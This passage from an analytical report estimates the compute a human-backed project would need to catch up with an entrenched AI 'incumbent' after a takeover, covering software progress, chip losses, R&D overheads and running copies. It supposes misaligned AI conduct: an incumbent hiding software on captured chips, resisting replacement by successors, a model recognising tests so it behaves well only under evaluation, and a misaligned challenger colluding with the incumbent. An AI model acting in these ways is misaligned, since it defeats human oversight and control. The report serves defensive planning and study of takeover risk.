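The older estimate of threefold a year is less affected, because it covers pretraining up to 2023, when distillation from stronger language models was rarer. A planner who uses that rate can reasonably add a saving for distillation. Dividing by three for a year of software progress and by three again for distillation lowers the requirement to about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the result from the tenfold rate. The distillation saving applies only once, so in later years software progress lowers the requirement by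 just threefold a year.

Compute estimates for a model normally include the pretraining of its base, as Epoch AI's figure for R1 includes V3, so a project that downloads the base can subtract that compute without double counting. The estimates usually leave out compute that went into a teacher model. A project doesn't have to repeat that training as long as the teacher, or a good collection of its outputs, is still available. If both are gone, the project will need more compute than the student's published figure.

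## Closing a gap while the incumbent keeps improving

The savings described so far apply to a fixed target, such as a level of capability that a model reached in 2026. If the incumbent keeps improving, the challenger has to match the level the incumbent will have reached when the project is ready. Whether it can depends on the size of the compute gap and how fast each side is growing.

### How much compute a point is worth

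The best open models trail the best closed ones by about 8 points on the ECI. According to Epoch AI's guide to the index, 5 points corresponded at its launch to roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could finish. At that rate, a model 8 points ahead would finish tasks about three times as long.

The paper behind the index also links points to compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, so that

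score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

The paper also supplied some of the estimates of software progress given earlier. It fits a slope, k, to three generations of Llama models. This slope measures what extra compute adds by itself, and it averages 0.168 per unit of ln(training compute).

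The paper uses different units from the ECI, but two models appear on both scales. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 in the paper and 130 points on the index, and GPT-5 has 2.65 and 150. One unit is therefore worth 23.8 points, and ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln(10) × 23.8, or 9.2 points. So

compute multiple = 10^(gap in points / 9.2)

With software held fixed, closing an 8-point gap takes 7.4 times as much compute. Ho and colleagues also estimate that a year of software progress adds 0.297 units at constant compute, or 7.1 points. If the incumbent doesn't improve during that year, the gap shrinks to 0.9 points, and the challenger can close it with 1.3 times its original compute.

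| Models used to estimate the slope | Points per tenfold compute | Multiple for 8 points, software fixed | Multiple after a year of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 9.9 | 6.5x | 1.2x |
| Llama 2 | 11.0 | 5.4x | 1.5x |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.6 | 16x | 0.6x |
| Average | 9.2 | 7.4x | 1.3x |

Suppose a project starts level with a model trained on 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount guessed above for Kimi K3. Using the average, it would need about 48,000 H100s for 90 days with fixed software, or about 8,000 after a year of software improvements. The multiples in the last column are closer together because the errors partly cancel. If compute adds few points, better software must have produced more of the past progress, so another year of it reduces the compute needed by more.

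The slope, meaning the points gained per tenfold increase in compute, is still uncertain. In Epoch AI's 2026 scores, Llama 2-70B is 15 points ahead of Llama 2-7B, which had a tenth of the compute. Llama 3.1-405B had about six times as much compute as Llama 3.1-70B but is only 3.5 points ahead, or less than 5 points per tenfold increase. Closing an 8-point gap takes 3.4 times the compute at 15 points per tenfold, and about 55 times at the lower rate. The lower rate could be noise, since the uncertainty ranges of the two Llama 3.1 scores overlap, but compute alone may add less at higher scores. Unlike current models, none of these reasons at length before answering.

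The conversion also gives the extra compute a developer would need using its own methods, which can differ a lot from what the leader used. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, so Moonshot would need 3.6 times as much compute to close the gap. Guesses of training compute put Claude Fable 5 at about 15 times Kimi K3. If those guesses are right, Moonshot got more from its compute than Anthropic did, perhaps partly because it learned from other companies' models.

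### An incumbent that stands still

An incumbent might stop improving because it has lost its training clusters, or because it does not trust a successor to keep its goals. If it leads by a factor R in effective compute and the challenger's effective compute grows by a factor gC each year, the challenger catches up after

years = ln(R) / ln(gC)

With R at 7.4 and a constant number of chips, sixfold yearly software progress closes the gap in about 14 months. Threefold progress takes 22 months, and tenfold progress takes 10 months. The training run then takes about another 90 days.

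If the incumbent stops improving, waiting for better methods can replace a lot of the hardware a challenger would otherwise need. This requires that someone keep improving the methods, possibly only the challenger's own researchers, and that people can tolerate the delay.

### An incumbent that grows

If the incumbent's effective compute also grows, by a factor gI each year, the gap after t years is R × (gI/gC)^t. It reaches 1 after

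years = ln(R) / ln(gC/gI)

| Challenger's yearly growth divided by incumbent's | 7.4-fold gap | 10-fold gap | 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | never | never | never |
| 1.5 | 4.9 years | 5.7 years | 11 years |
| 2 | 2.9 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 1.8 years | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 0.9 years | 1 year | 2 years |

To close a hundredfold gap in two years, the challenger must grow ten times as fast as the incumbent in each of them.

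Recent frontier models show how hard that could be. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, Epoch AI finds, compared with 6 points for models that do not reason at length. By the conversion above, 14 points a year means that effective compute grows about 33-fold. Multiplying the fivefold yearly growth in training compute by sixfold software progress gives 30, which is close. (The agreement is partly built in, because Ho and colleagues derived their software estimate from much the same frontier trend.)

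If both sides benefit equally from better software, it cancels out of the formula, and only growth in hardware matters. Suppose the incumbent took 10^27 FLOP to train and the challenger has 3,200 H100s, enough for 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. To match the incumbent's training compute in a 90-day run two years from now, the challenger would need 320,000 H100s if that compute stays constant, or 8 million if it keeps growing fivefold a year. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2026, estimated from its spending, would be roughly 5 million.

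An incumbent might not sustain that growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs cost about $500 million in compute and projects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. If companies stopped investing on that scale, training compute would grow much more slowly. A takeover could easily scare investors away, unless the incumbent had its own income or could force people to build for it.

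The formula assumes that both sides grow steadily, but a government could give a project most of its chips at once. The challenger could then catch up, but it would have limited time to act if the incumbent later pulled ahead again. It would still have to aim above the incumbent's current level, because at 33-fold yearly growth the incumbent's effective compute grows 2.4-fold during a 90-day training run. If the challenger doesn't update its methods after the first day, it would need about 770,000 H100s instead of 320,000.

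Real developers often stay a roughly constant distance apart. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, though the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. At 14 points a year, a seven-month gap equals about 8 points.

### When a growing gap matters less

A widening gap in compute does not always widen the gap in performance. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that diminishing returns eventually leave even a company that scales exponentially faster with little advantage. Its main measure of performance is loss. Better hardware and software help everyone, so a developer on a fixed budget also keeps reaching lower loss. Once both developers' models are close to the lowest achievable loss, they differ little in loss.

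A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues showed that the result depends on the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap closes in the long run for any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a fixed test. For a measure without a limit, apart from some irregular cases, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log(log(compute)). The ECI rises in proportion to log(compute), which is too fast for the gap to close. If an incumbent's training compute grows fivefold a year, a challenger with the same software and a constant number of chips falls 6.4 ECI points further behind every year.

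So if both sides can eventually do a task almost perfectly, a challenger can nearly close the gap even while the incumbent grows faster. Securing a small, isolated network might be such a task. But Fogelson and colleagues warn that a measure with a ceiling often has a related measure without one. Accuracy stops at 100%, while the number of nines in 99.9% or 99.99% can keep rising. A defender facing thousands of attacks needs those extra nines, because even a low error rate would probably let some attacks through. By one standard scaling law, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.

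The theorem doesn't help the challenger in a direct contest. The chance of winning also has an upper limit, but the challenger's chance depends on both sides' compute, so it keeps falling as the incumbent's compute grows relative to the challenger's. By the Hex formula, a challenger with a hundredth of the incumbent's effective compute wins about 0.3% of the time.

### Whether ingenuity can replace a tenfold shortage

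If the challenger cannot match the incumbent's chips, it would have to use its own far more efficiently. In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked whether companies with about ten times less compute than the leaders could keep up by innovating faster, copying the leaders' methods or distilling their models. He concluded that all three together would probably fall short, mainly because a technique that both sides use narrows the gap only if the side with less compute gains more from it.

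Scarcity pushes developers to be efficient, and a risky idea costs less to try on a small training run than on a huge one. But large companies can test more ideas, and some improvements save more compute at larger scales. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Ho notes that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

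DeepSeek's R1 is a better example of copying. It came out within months of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and makes a speculative guess of 4 × 10^25 for o1. By the conversion above, a model trained with a tenth of the compute should score about 9 points lower, but R1 scored only 3 points below o1. DeepSeek made up the other 6 points by other means, equivalent to using about five times as much compute. Some of that gain came from a few months of general progress, because R1 was built on a newer model than o1 presumably was.

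The other example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, knowing AlphaFold 2's broad design but not its exact architecture or training methods. RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute (1.4 × 10^21 FLOP versus 3 × 10^21) and scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

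Ho accepts that both cases show real copying and gives several reasons why it does not close the gap:

- Even a developer that knew at once how to copy a new model would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader moved on.
- The leaders copy too, especially from open models, and researchers move in both directions.
- Smaller developers such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still spend more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not spared them the research.
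- In one economic study, when other firms in similar technologies raised their research spending by 10%, a firm's own market value rose by only 2% to 3%. That is a loose comparison, but it does not suggest an effect worth a factor of ten.

Even with the savings from distillation, he expects a gap to remain. He does not rule out that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could close it, and he describes his evidence as limited.

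Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using data on 809 models. They relate each model's MMLU-Pro benchmark score to its compute, release date and developer. Compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, so they expect developers without much of it to fall behind there. Efficiency matters much more below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold over the period studied.

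Their data also show that, after adjusting for compute, date and developer, models at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. A tenfold shortage is well within that spread, which gives some reason for hope, but a project cannot choose to land at the top of it, and some of the spread probably comes from models specialised for the test. The frontier result is also less reliable than it sounds, because it comes from breaking down the scores of two models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and one of Meta's, and the data end in March 2025, before most reasoning models were released.

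A general rival probably couldn't close a tenfold gap through ingenuity, but closing a gap of three to five times looks realistic judging by R1. Conditions might be worse after a takeover, since an incumbent would publish nothing and would not lose employees to competitors. But if staff from the company that built the incumbent joined the rival project, and the project kept its own methods secret, it could copy more from the incumbent than the incumbent could copy from it.

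### When the incumbent does its own research

The catch-up formula assumes constant growth rates, but an incumbent that can do AI research may speed up. Better software lets it run more copies of itself as researchers on the same chips, those copies improve the software further, and the process repeats.

Whether this accelerates depends on the returns to research, r. Epoch AI defines r so that doubling the total research effort to date multiplies compute efficiency by 2^r. If the number of chips is fixed and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to efficiency, each doubling of total effort takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, so growth is steady when r is exactly 1. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 29% less time than the last, and progress accelerates until something else limits it. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer, and progress slows.

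If r is above 1, even a short delay leaves a challenger with a very large gap to close. At 33-fold yearly growth, a seven-month lag is a gap of about 8 times in effective compute. If the incumbent then improved three times as fast, the same lag would be a gap of about 450 times. A challenger that automated its own research could later accelerate in the same way, though it might never get the chance to do so.

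Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Ho pointed out in his February 2026 review that these estimates assume threefold yearly software progress. If the true figure is tenfold, r roughly doubles by the definition above, which would raise many of the estimates past 1.

He also gives a reason to think these figures are too high. They attribute all of the progress to researchers, but part of it may have come from growth in training compute. In experiments with older architectures, Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefit of a few important changes grew with scale. Efficiency would therefore have kept rising as developers scaled up, even without new inventions. In that case, an incumbent with a fixed number of chips would improve much more slowly than past rates suggest. Researchers also need large experiments to find out what works. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has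 said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale.

Automated researchers might get around this bottleneck by finding methods that keep their advantage at large scale, or by building better training data and reinforcement learning tasks, which may depend less on the size of the run. Ho thinks such gains are probably hard to find, since people would otherwise have found more already, but he admits that a very capable AI might do better. He considers a software explosion less likely than he did before looking into the evidence, but still gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software gain within a year.

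Trammell (2026) argues separately, in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, that only so much research can happen at the same time. Two teams that make the same discovery produce only one discovery, and no number of engineers can double a factory's productivity in ten minutes if the improvements take several rounds of testing. Standard models leave out these limits by assuming that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. In AI research, experiments contain steps that must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can divide up the work and learn from each other's results.

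In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the technology for using it in parallel, such as systems that coordinate teams of AI agents. If that technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual forecast of an explosion holds. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows but faster than AI technology in general, the explosion comes later. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

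Trammell also lists reasons the limits to parallel work may matter less for AI researchers. They can start with identical knowledge and share their code and results immediately, so they may be far easier to coordinate than people. They can become more intelligent as well as more numerous, and they presumably won't leave to start a competitor. Copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots now, but developers could eventually make them more varied. Trammell claims only that hardly anyone has measured the limits, not that they will prevent an explosion. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

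If those limits are tight, they favour the side with fewer chips. An incumbent with a hundred times as many automated researchers might make discoveries only a few times faster, because most of the copies would duplicate each other's work. But it would keep its full advantage in training compute and in the number of copies it could run in a conflict.

Constant growth is therefore not a cautious assumption for a planner. If the incumbent can already do most AI research itself, a project that expects to need several years to catch up is betting that r is below 1 or that one of the bottlenecks will limit the incumbent's growth.

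### When the incumbent loses chips

People could also try to slow the incumbent by taking away its hardware. With fewer chips, the trained model would be just as capable, but it could run fewer copies and would take longer to train a successor. That would bring it closer to the frozen incumbent in the first calculation.

Destroying a developer's chips does little to set it back while new ones keep arriving. If an attack had destroyed 90% of OpenAI's fleet at the start of 2025 and deliveries had continued as before, the fleet would still have reached about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, instead of 1.74 million. OpenAI would have been less than two months behind schedule.

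A quantitative model of military strikes on American and Chinese AI hardware shows the same pattern. It forecasts each country's compute and the software progress that compute supports, then removes some of the hardware and measures how much later the country reaches a given level of AI. A one-time loss of 50% to 90% of installed compute hardly changes the date. Destroying the few factories that make and package advanced chips causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if it happens before the country has installed most of the chips it will need. Attacking both the installed compute and the factories stays effective for longer.

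Destroying 90% of existing compute and then 90% of each month's new compute causes the longest delays, but no attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years. The attacker would have to hit several dozen sites. The defender could offset much of the damage by giving 90% of its surviving compute to its leading project and using all of that for research, which would nearly cancel the delay from a combined attack.

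A delay of a few years could still help a challenger a lot. If the incumbent made no progress for three years and the challenger's software improved threefold a year, a 27-fold gap would close without any extra chips. The delays in the model slow the incumbent but don't stop it, because it keeps doing research on whatever hardware it has left.

The model deals with rival states, and several of its assumptions might not hold for an entrenched AI. It assumes the defender keeps funding and building data centres at the planned rate. An incumbent that relied on human suppliers could lose its supply of new chips if people refused to deliver them, while one that controlled the suppliers might recover faster than a state. The model covers only attacks on compute and chip production, so it leaves out cyberattacks, lost staff and economic pressure. It also omits any third party that needs the same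 factories. If the challenger buys its chips from the same place as the incumbent, destroying that supply stops both from adding hardware and leaves the gap unchanged.

Capturing chips would help a challenger more than destroying them. Suppose the incumbent has 900,000 chips and the project has 100,000. The project could match the incumbent's hardware by capturing 400,000 chips, which would give each side 500,000. To match it by destroying chips, the project would have to destroy 800,000, leaving each side with only 100,000. Before using the captured chips, the project would need to make sure the incumbent had left no hidden software on the machines, which could be difficult if the incumbent is better at hiding software than the project is at finding it.

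## Compute for experiments, alignment work and running copies

The chip counts so far mostly cover the final training run. A project also needs compute to find out which methods work, to check that the challenger is on people's side, and to run copies of it against the incumbent. Commercial developers have similar needs, and some of their spending is public.

### What developers spend before the final run

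OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, about a tenth of it on the final training runs for its released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compare OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they went public. Dividing a company's total R&D compute spending by its spending on final runs gives a multiplier, which is about 10 for OpenAI.

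| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

The rest of the money paid for small trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

All three figures are rough. Epoch AI based its OpenAI figure on press reports of documents the company had shown investors, which listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years", so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion. The largest final run was GPT-4.5's, which used an estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At the middle of those ranges, renting the chips would cost about $390 million.

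MiniMax's figure depends heavily on its video model Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's multiplier could be as high as 8. Denain and Wu assume that the Chinese companies achieved 15% to 35% utilisation in pretraining. If the companies achieved the 40% this report uses, their final runs took fewer chip-hours, and the multipliers are about 14 for Z.ai and 8 for MiniMax.

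Denain and Wu warn that spending is not the same as FLOP, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. But spending is the better measure for counting chips, because a project has to rent or own idle chips as well as busy ones.

The multiplier applies to chip-hours, so a project can meet part of it by running its chips for longer instead of using more of them. A final run of 10^26 FLOP takes 32,000 H100s for 90 days, which is about the same number of chip-hours as 8,000 H100s for a year. The table shows how many chips the whole programme would need. The minimum is 32,000 because the final run has to finish in 90 days.

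| Multiplier | H100s, one-year programme | H100s, two-year programme |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 4.4 | 35,000 | 32,000 |
| 8.1 | 65,000 | 32,000 |
| 10.4 | 83,000 | 42,000 |

A project with a year to spend and MiniMax's multiplier needs hardly any more chips than the final run does, because it can experiment for nine months and then train on the same chips. A project in a hurry has to buy the same chip-hours all at once, which takes more chips. But the slower plan gives the incumbent more time to improve.

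### What would change the multiplier

A follower should be able to skip some of the leaders' experiments. MiniMax's low multiplier fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu say three companies are too few to settle it. A challenger can also drop work unrelated to its purpose, such as the video generator Sora, which was part of OpenAI's 2024 budget.

Choosing experiments better could save more compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how efficiently AI systems do research on eight open-ended problems typical of frontier AI development. The system being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, which is the same for every system, runs the experiments. Each attempt ends after 40 H100-hours of compute or 120 hours of real time. Systems are compared with the best attempt on each task by 24 human experts, and a system that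 reaches the expert's score with half the experiment compute counts as twice as efficient.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average expert attempt cost about 30 times as much as one by the model. If the 2.3-fold efficiency gain applied to all compute outside the final run, OpenAI's multiplier would fall from 10.4 to 5.1 and MiniMax's from 4.4 to 2.5. At the low end of the interval, 1.15, OpenAI's would fall only to 9.2.

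That is a generous reading. Much of the spending outside final training runs goes on things like synthetic data, which choosing better experiments does not make cheaper. The tasks are also tiny compared with real training runs. A 10^26 FLOP run takes about 70 million H100-hours, and some ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale.

A project might also lack access to the best AI researcher, which could be the incumbent itself. Efficiency on TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that pace, an open model seven months behind Opus 5.5 would be about five times less efficient, and so worse than the human experts. But the rapid pace may be partly an artefact of the measure. Measured by the models' final scores, progress has not sped up, and the doubling time is 14.6 months.

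Other factors raise the multiplier. All three companies could borrow freely from competitors, which a project might not be able to do after a takeover. Final runs can also fail. If each attempt has a one-in-three chance of producing an unusable model, a project would need one and a half attempts on average. Research also increasingly involves running AI agents as well as training models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about once a month.

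The multiplier could also be higher than 10. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks its total development probably took more compute, because OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose to about $9 billion in 2025. If GPT-5's final run used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is a speculative estimate, renting the chips for it would have cost about $90 million, or 1% of that budget. The budget also covered many other things, so a multiplier of 100 would be far too high for a challenger. Even so, the cost of the final run is a poor guide to the cost of developing the methods behind it.

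For a project with a good public recipe and competent staff, 4 seems a reasonable guess, with a range from about 2 to 10. A team that had to discover a new method should plan on the upper end.

### The cost of making the challenger safe

If the challenger is itself misaligned, people will face two hostile systems instead of one. Nobody seems to have published what share of a frontier developer's compute goes to safety training, evaluation or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The available figures come from promises, recommendations and small academic experiments.

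*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites the best-known promise and recommendation. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. If safety takes 20% of the whole budget, the total has to be 1.25 times what the other work needs, and if it takes a third, 1.5 times. Measuring the real share would be hard even with access to a company's records, because safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research and can also advance capabilities.

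Small experiments suggest that alignment training takes little compute. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) tests a way to keep a model from becoming less safe as it learns to reason. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15 GPU-hours without the safety penalty and 20 to 22 with it. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the penalty raised the time from about one hour to four. Across the whole study, training took about 120 GPU-hours, evaluation 10, and diagnostics of the models' internal workings 2.

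*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) used a more elaborate method, in which one model learns to score how harmful an answer is and another learns to avoid bad scores. A full cycle took 232 to 240 hours of chip time, or about two and a half days on a server with four Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100.

By comparison, pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes more than 400,000 H100-hours. If a large model had the same one-third to one-half overhead as the 7-billion-parameter experiment, and post-training used a fifth of the large model's compute, the total would rise by 7% to 9%. But these methods mostly teach a model to refuse harmful requests or keep it from forgetting how to refuse them. Getting a system to stay loyal while it fights another AI is a much harder problem, and there is no reason to expect the same overhead.

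Safety training can also begin during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic documents to the normal training text. This method needs no new algorithm and had only a marginal effect on general ability. Developers call any loss of ability from safety work a safety tax. At 9.2 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute, making up a tax of one point takes 1.3 times as much training compute, and making up three points takes 2.1 times as much. If the safest version of the challenger is noticeably weaker, making up the difference could easily take more compute than the safety training.

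Testing for rare misbehaviour is expensive. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one run in n, testers need about 3n runs with no misbehaviour. Suppose each run costs $168, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on the simulated network described earlier. Ruling out a misbehaviour rate of one in 10,000 at that confidence would take about 30,000 runs and $5 million, enough to rent about 1,200 H100s for 90 days. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about $500 million, more than three times the rent for a 10^26 FLOP training run. More runs don't help if the model can recognise a test, because it might behave well in all of them.

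The largest demand on compute may come from repeating the final training run. The project might have to do this if testers find that the challenger has goals of its own and can't remove them. It would double the compute used for the final run and take another 90 days. An allowance of 1.25 to 1.5 times the rest of the compute budget is therefore a planning assumption with little evidence behind it. It covers a serious programme of research and testing, but not a second final run.

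### How many chips hold one copy

Running a trained model takes far less hardware than training it. As in training, memory determines the minimum cluster size. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model, has 1.6 trillion parameters. SemiAnalysis's tests store each one in 4 bits, or half a byte, so the parameters take up 0.8 terabytes. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take 1.4 terabytes in the same format.

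| Chip | Memory | Chips to hold DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chips to hold Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 10 | 18 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 6 | 10 |
| GB200 | 192 GB | 5 | 8 |
| GB300 | 288 GB | 3 | 5 |

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which is about how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. This is mainly because training processes far more text. An agent that writes 30 tokens a second produces about 230 million tokens in 90 days. A training run processes perhaps 30 trillion in that time, with three times as many operations per token, so it does as much arithmetic as about 390,000 such agents. Eighteen H100s have enough memory to hold Kimi K3, but they would need about 88 years to perform the 2 × 10^25 FLOP that it may have taken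 to train.

### From one copy to thousands of agents

A cluster that holds one copy of a model can run many agents at once, each with its own conversation. To write a token, the chips have to read the model's active parameters from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic. Once they have read the parameters, they can also use them for other agents' next tokens.

Memory limits how many agents the 18 H100s can run on Kimi K3. Their processing speed could support more than 1,000 agents at 30 tokens a second each, but memory runs out long before that because it has to hold a record of everything each agent has read and written, which grows as the agent works. In one SemiAnalysis comparison, GB300s served DeepSeek V4 Pro up to 2.83 times as fast as GB200s, partly because GB300s have 50% more memory.

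Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) measures how many agents real hardware can support. The test replays recorded sessions in which coding agents fixed problems in public software. Sessions run up to 200 turns, and requests average about 27,000 input tokens. The test adds agents until the system misses a speed target. Nvidia reports that, for DeepSeek V4 Pro at 30 tokens a second, a GB300 supports 57.5 agents and an H200 supports 1.4.

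That 41-fold difference probably overstates the gap between the chips. Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200s and cautions that the H200s may have more room for improvement. Even so, H100-equivalents are a poor guide to how many copies a fleet can run. A GB300 does only about 2.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so a fleet of 1,000 H100-equivalents could run 1,400 agents if it were made up of H200s, or 23,000 if it were made up of GB300s.

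A challenger at the 2026 frontier would probably be more expensive to run than DeepSeek V4 Pro. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used forecasts of memory-chip shipments to estimate how many agents the AI hardware made from 2025 to 2027 could run. They estimated about 1.9 billion agents for DeepSeek V4 Pro and, for the most capable models, enough agents to work the hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. That is about 33 million to 170 million agents running day and night. If the DeepSeek estimate assumes 57.5 agents per GB300, the estimate for the most capable models implies only one to five.

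The price of the network attacks gives a rough check on the estimate of one to five agents per GB300, or 0.5 to 2.5 H100-equivalents per agent. At the median cost and time, GPT-6.2 Astra's runs cost about $11 an hour, enough to rent five or six H100s. That price presumably includes OpenAI's profit, so the number of H100s actually used should be lower, which is consistent with the estimate.

| H100-equivalents | DeepSeek V4 Pro agents on H200s | DeepSeek V4 Pro agents on GB300s | Top-model agents on GB300s |
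|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 23,000 | 400–2,000 |
| 32,000 | 45,000 | 740,000 | 13,000–64,000 |
| 320,000 | 450,000 | 7.4 million | 130,000–640,000 |
| 1.7 million | 2.4 million | 39 million | 680,000–3.4 million |

A project that keeps its training cluster already has the compute listed in the second or third row of the table. Commercial developers must run models for customers while training new ones, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and running models. A challenger has no customers, so it can use every chip for development and then switch them all to running copies. Defending one network with 1,000 agents would take 500 to 2,500 H100-equivalents, a small fraction of what training required.

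### The incumbent's advantage in numbers

An incumbent with more hardware benefits too, because it can run more copies of itself. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems would not need to be cleverer than people to defeat them, because they could become so numerous. Using a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, he estimated that the compute used to train the first human-level AI could afterwards run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

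The compute used to train a current model can't run as many copies as Karnofsky describes. The compute that may have trained Kimi K3 could run about 100,000 agents for a year in theory, and fewer in practice. But Karnofsky's conclusion also holds if the copies run on a fleet much larger than the training cluster, and Li and Bye estimate that all the hardware made through 2027 could run tens or hundreds of millions of copies.

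Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu call the underlying pattern "train once, deploy many". A developer with more chips can train a better model and also run more copies of it. If the incumbent has ten times the challenger's hardware and trains with ten times the compute, its model scores about 9 ECI points higher. If that model is also about three times as large, following the Chinchilla rule, each copy needs roughly three times the hardware, so the incumbent can still run about three times as many copies as the challenger.

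To match the incumbent generally, then, the challenger's largest need could be chips for running copies of its model. If an incumbent had as much compute as OpenAI did at the end of 2025 and used half of it to run copies, it would be using about 870,000 H100-equivalents. The challenger would need the same amount to run as many copies of an equally demanding model, which is almost three times as many chips as a 90-day training run of 10^27 FLOP takes. The number of copies matters more when the incumbent can attack thousands of places at once, and less where copies would mostly duplicate each other's work, as in Trammell's argument about parallel research.

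The gap in copies can also widen faster than the gap in training compute. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The estimate combines chip sales with an index from *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) that counts memory and communication between chips as well as speed. If the incumbent's hardware grew with the world's, a challenger with the same chips as last year would fall behind by a factor of 4.6 in its capacity to run copies. Better serving software would offset some of this, and in June Artificial Analysis was seeing set-ups for DeepSeek V4 Pro improve almost daily.

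Karnofsky doubts that a balance of power among many AI systems would protect people if the systems had different goals from people and were willing to cooperate against them. A misaligned challenger might therefore add its copies to the incumbent's side, which is a good reason not to cut the alignment budget to pay for more chips.

Either system is also hard to destroy because it can run on so few chips. Barnett notes that the parameters of the top open models total around a terabyte and that people may be unable to verify that every copy of a dangerous model is gone. If a challenger captured 99% of the incumbent's chips, the incumbent could run only a hundredth as many copies, but with a large fleet that could still be thousands.

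### Thinking longer instead of training more

A project that can't train its model enough can let it spend longer on each problem, either by reasoning at greater length or by making many attempts and keeping the best. In Jones's Hex experiments, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needed about fifteen times as much compute per move to play equally well. Nobody seems to have published a similarly clear ratio for current frontier language models.

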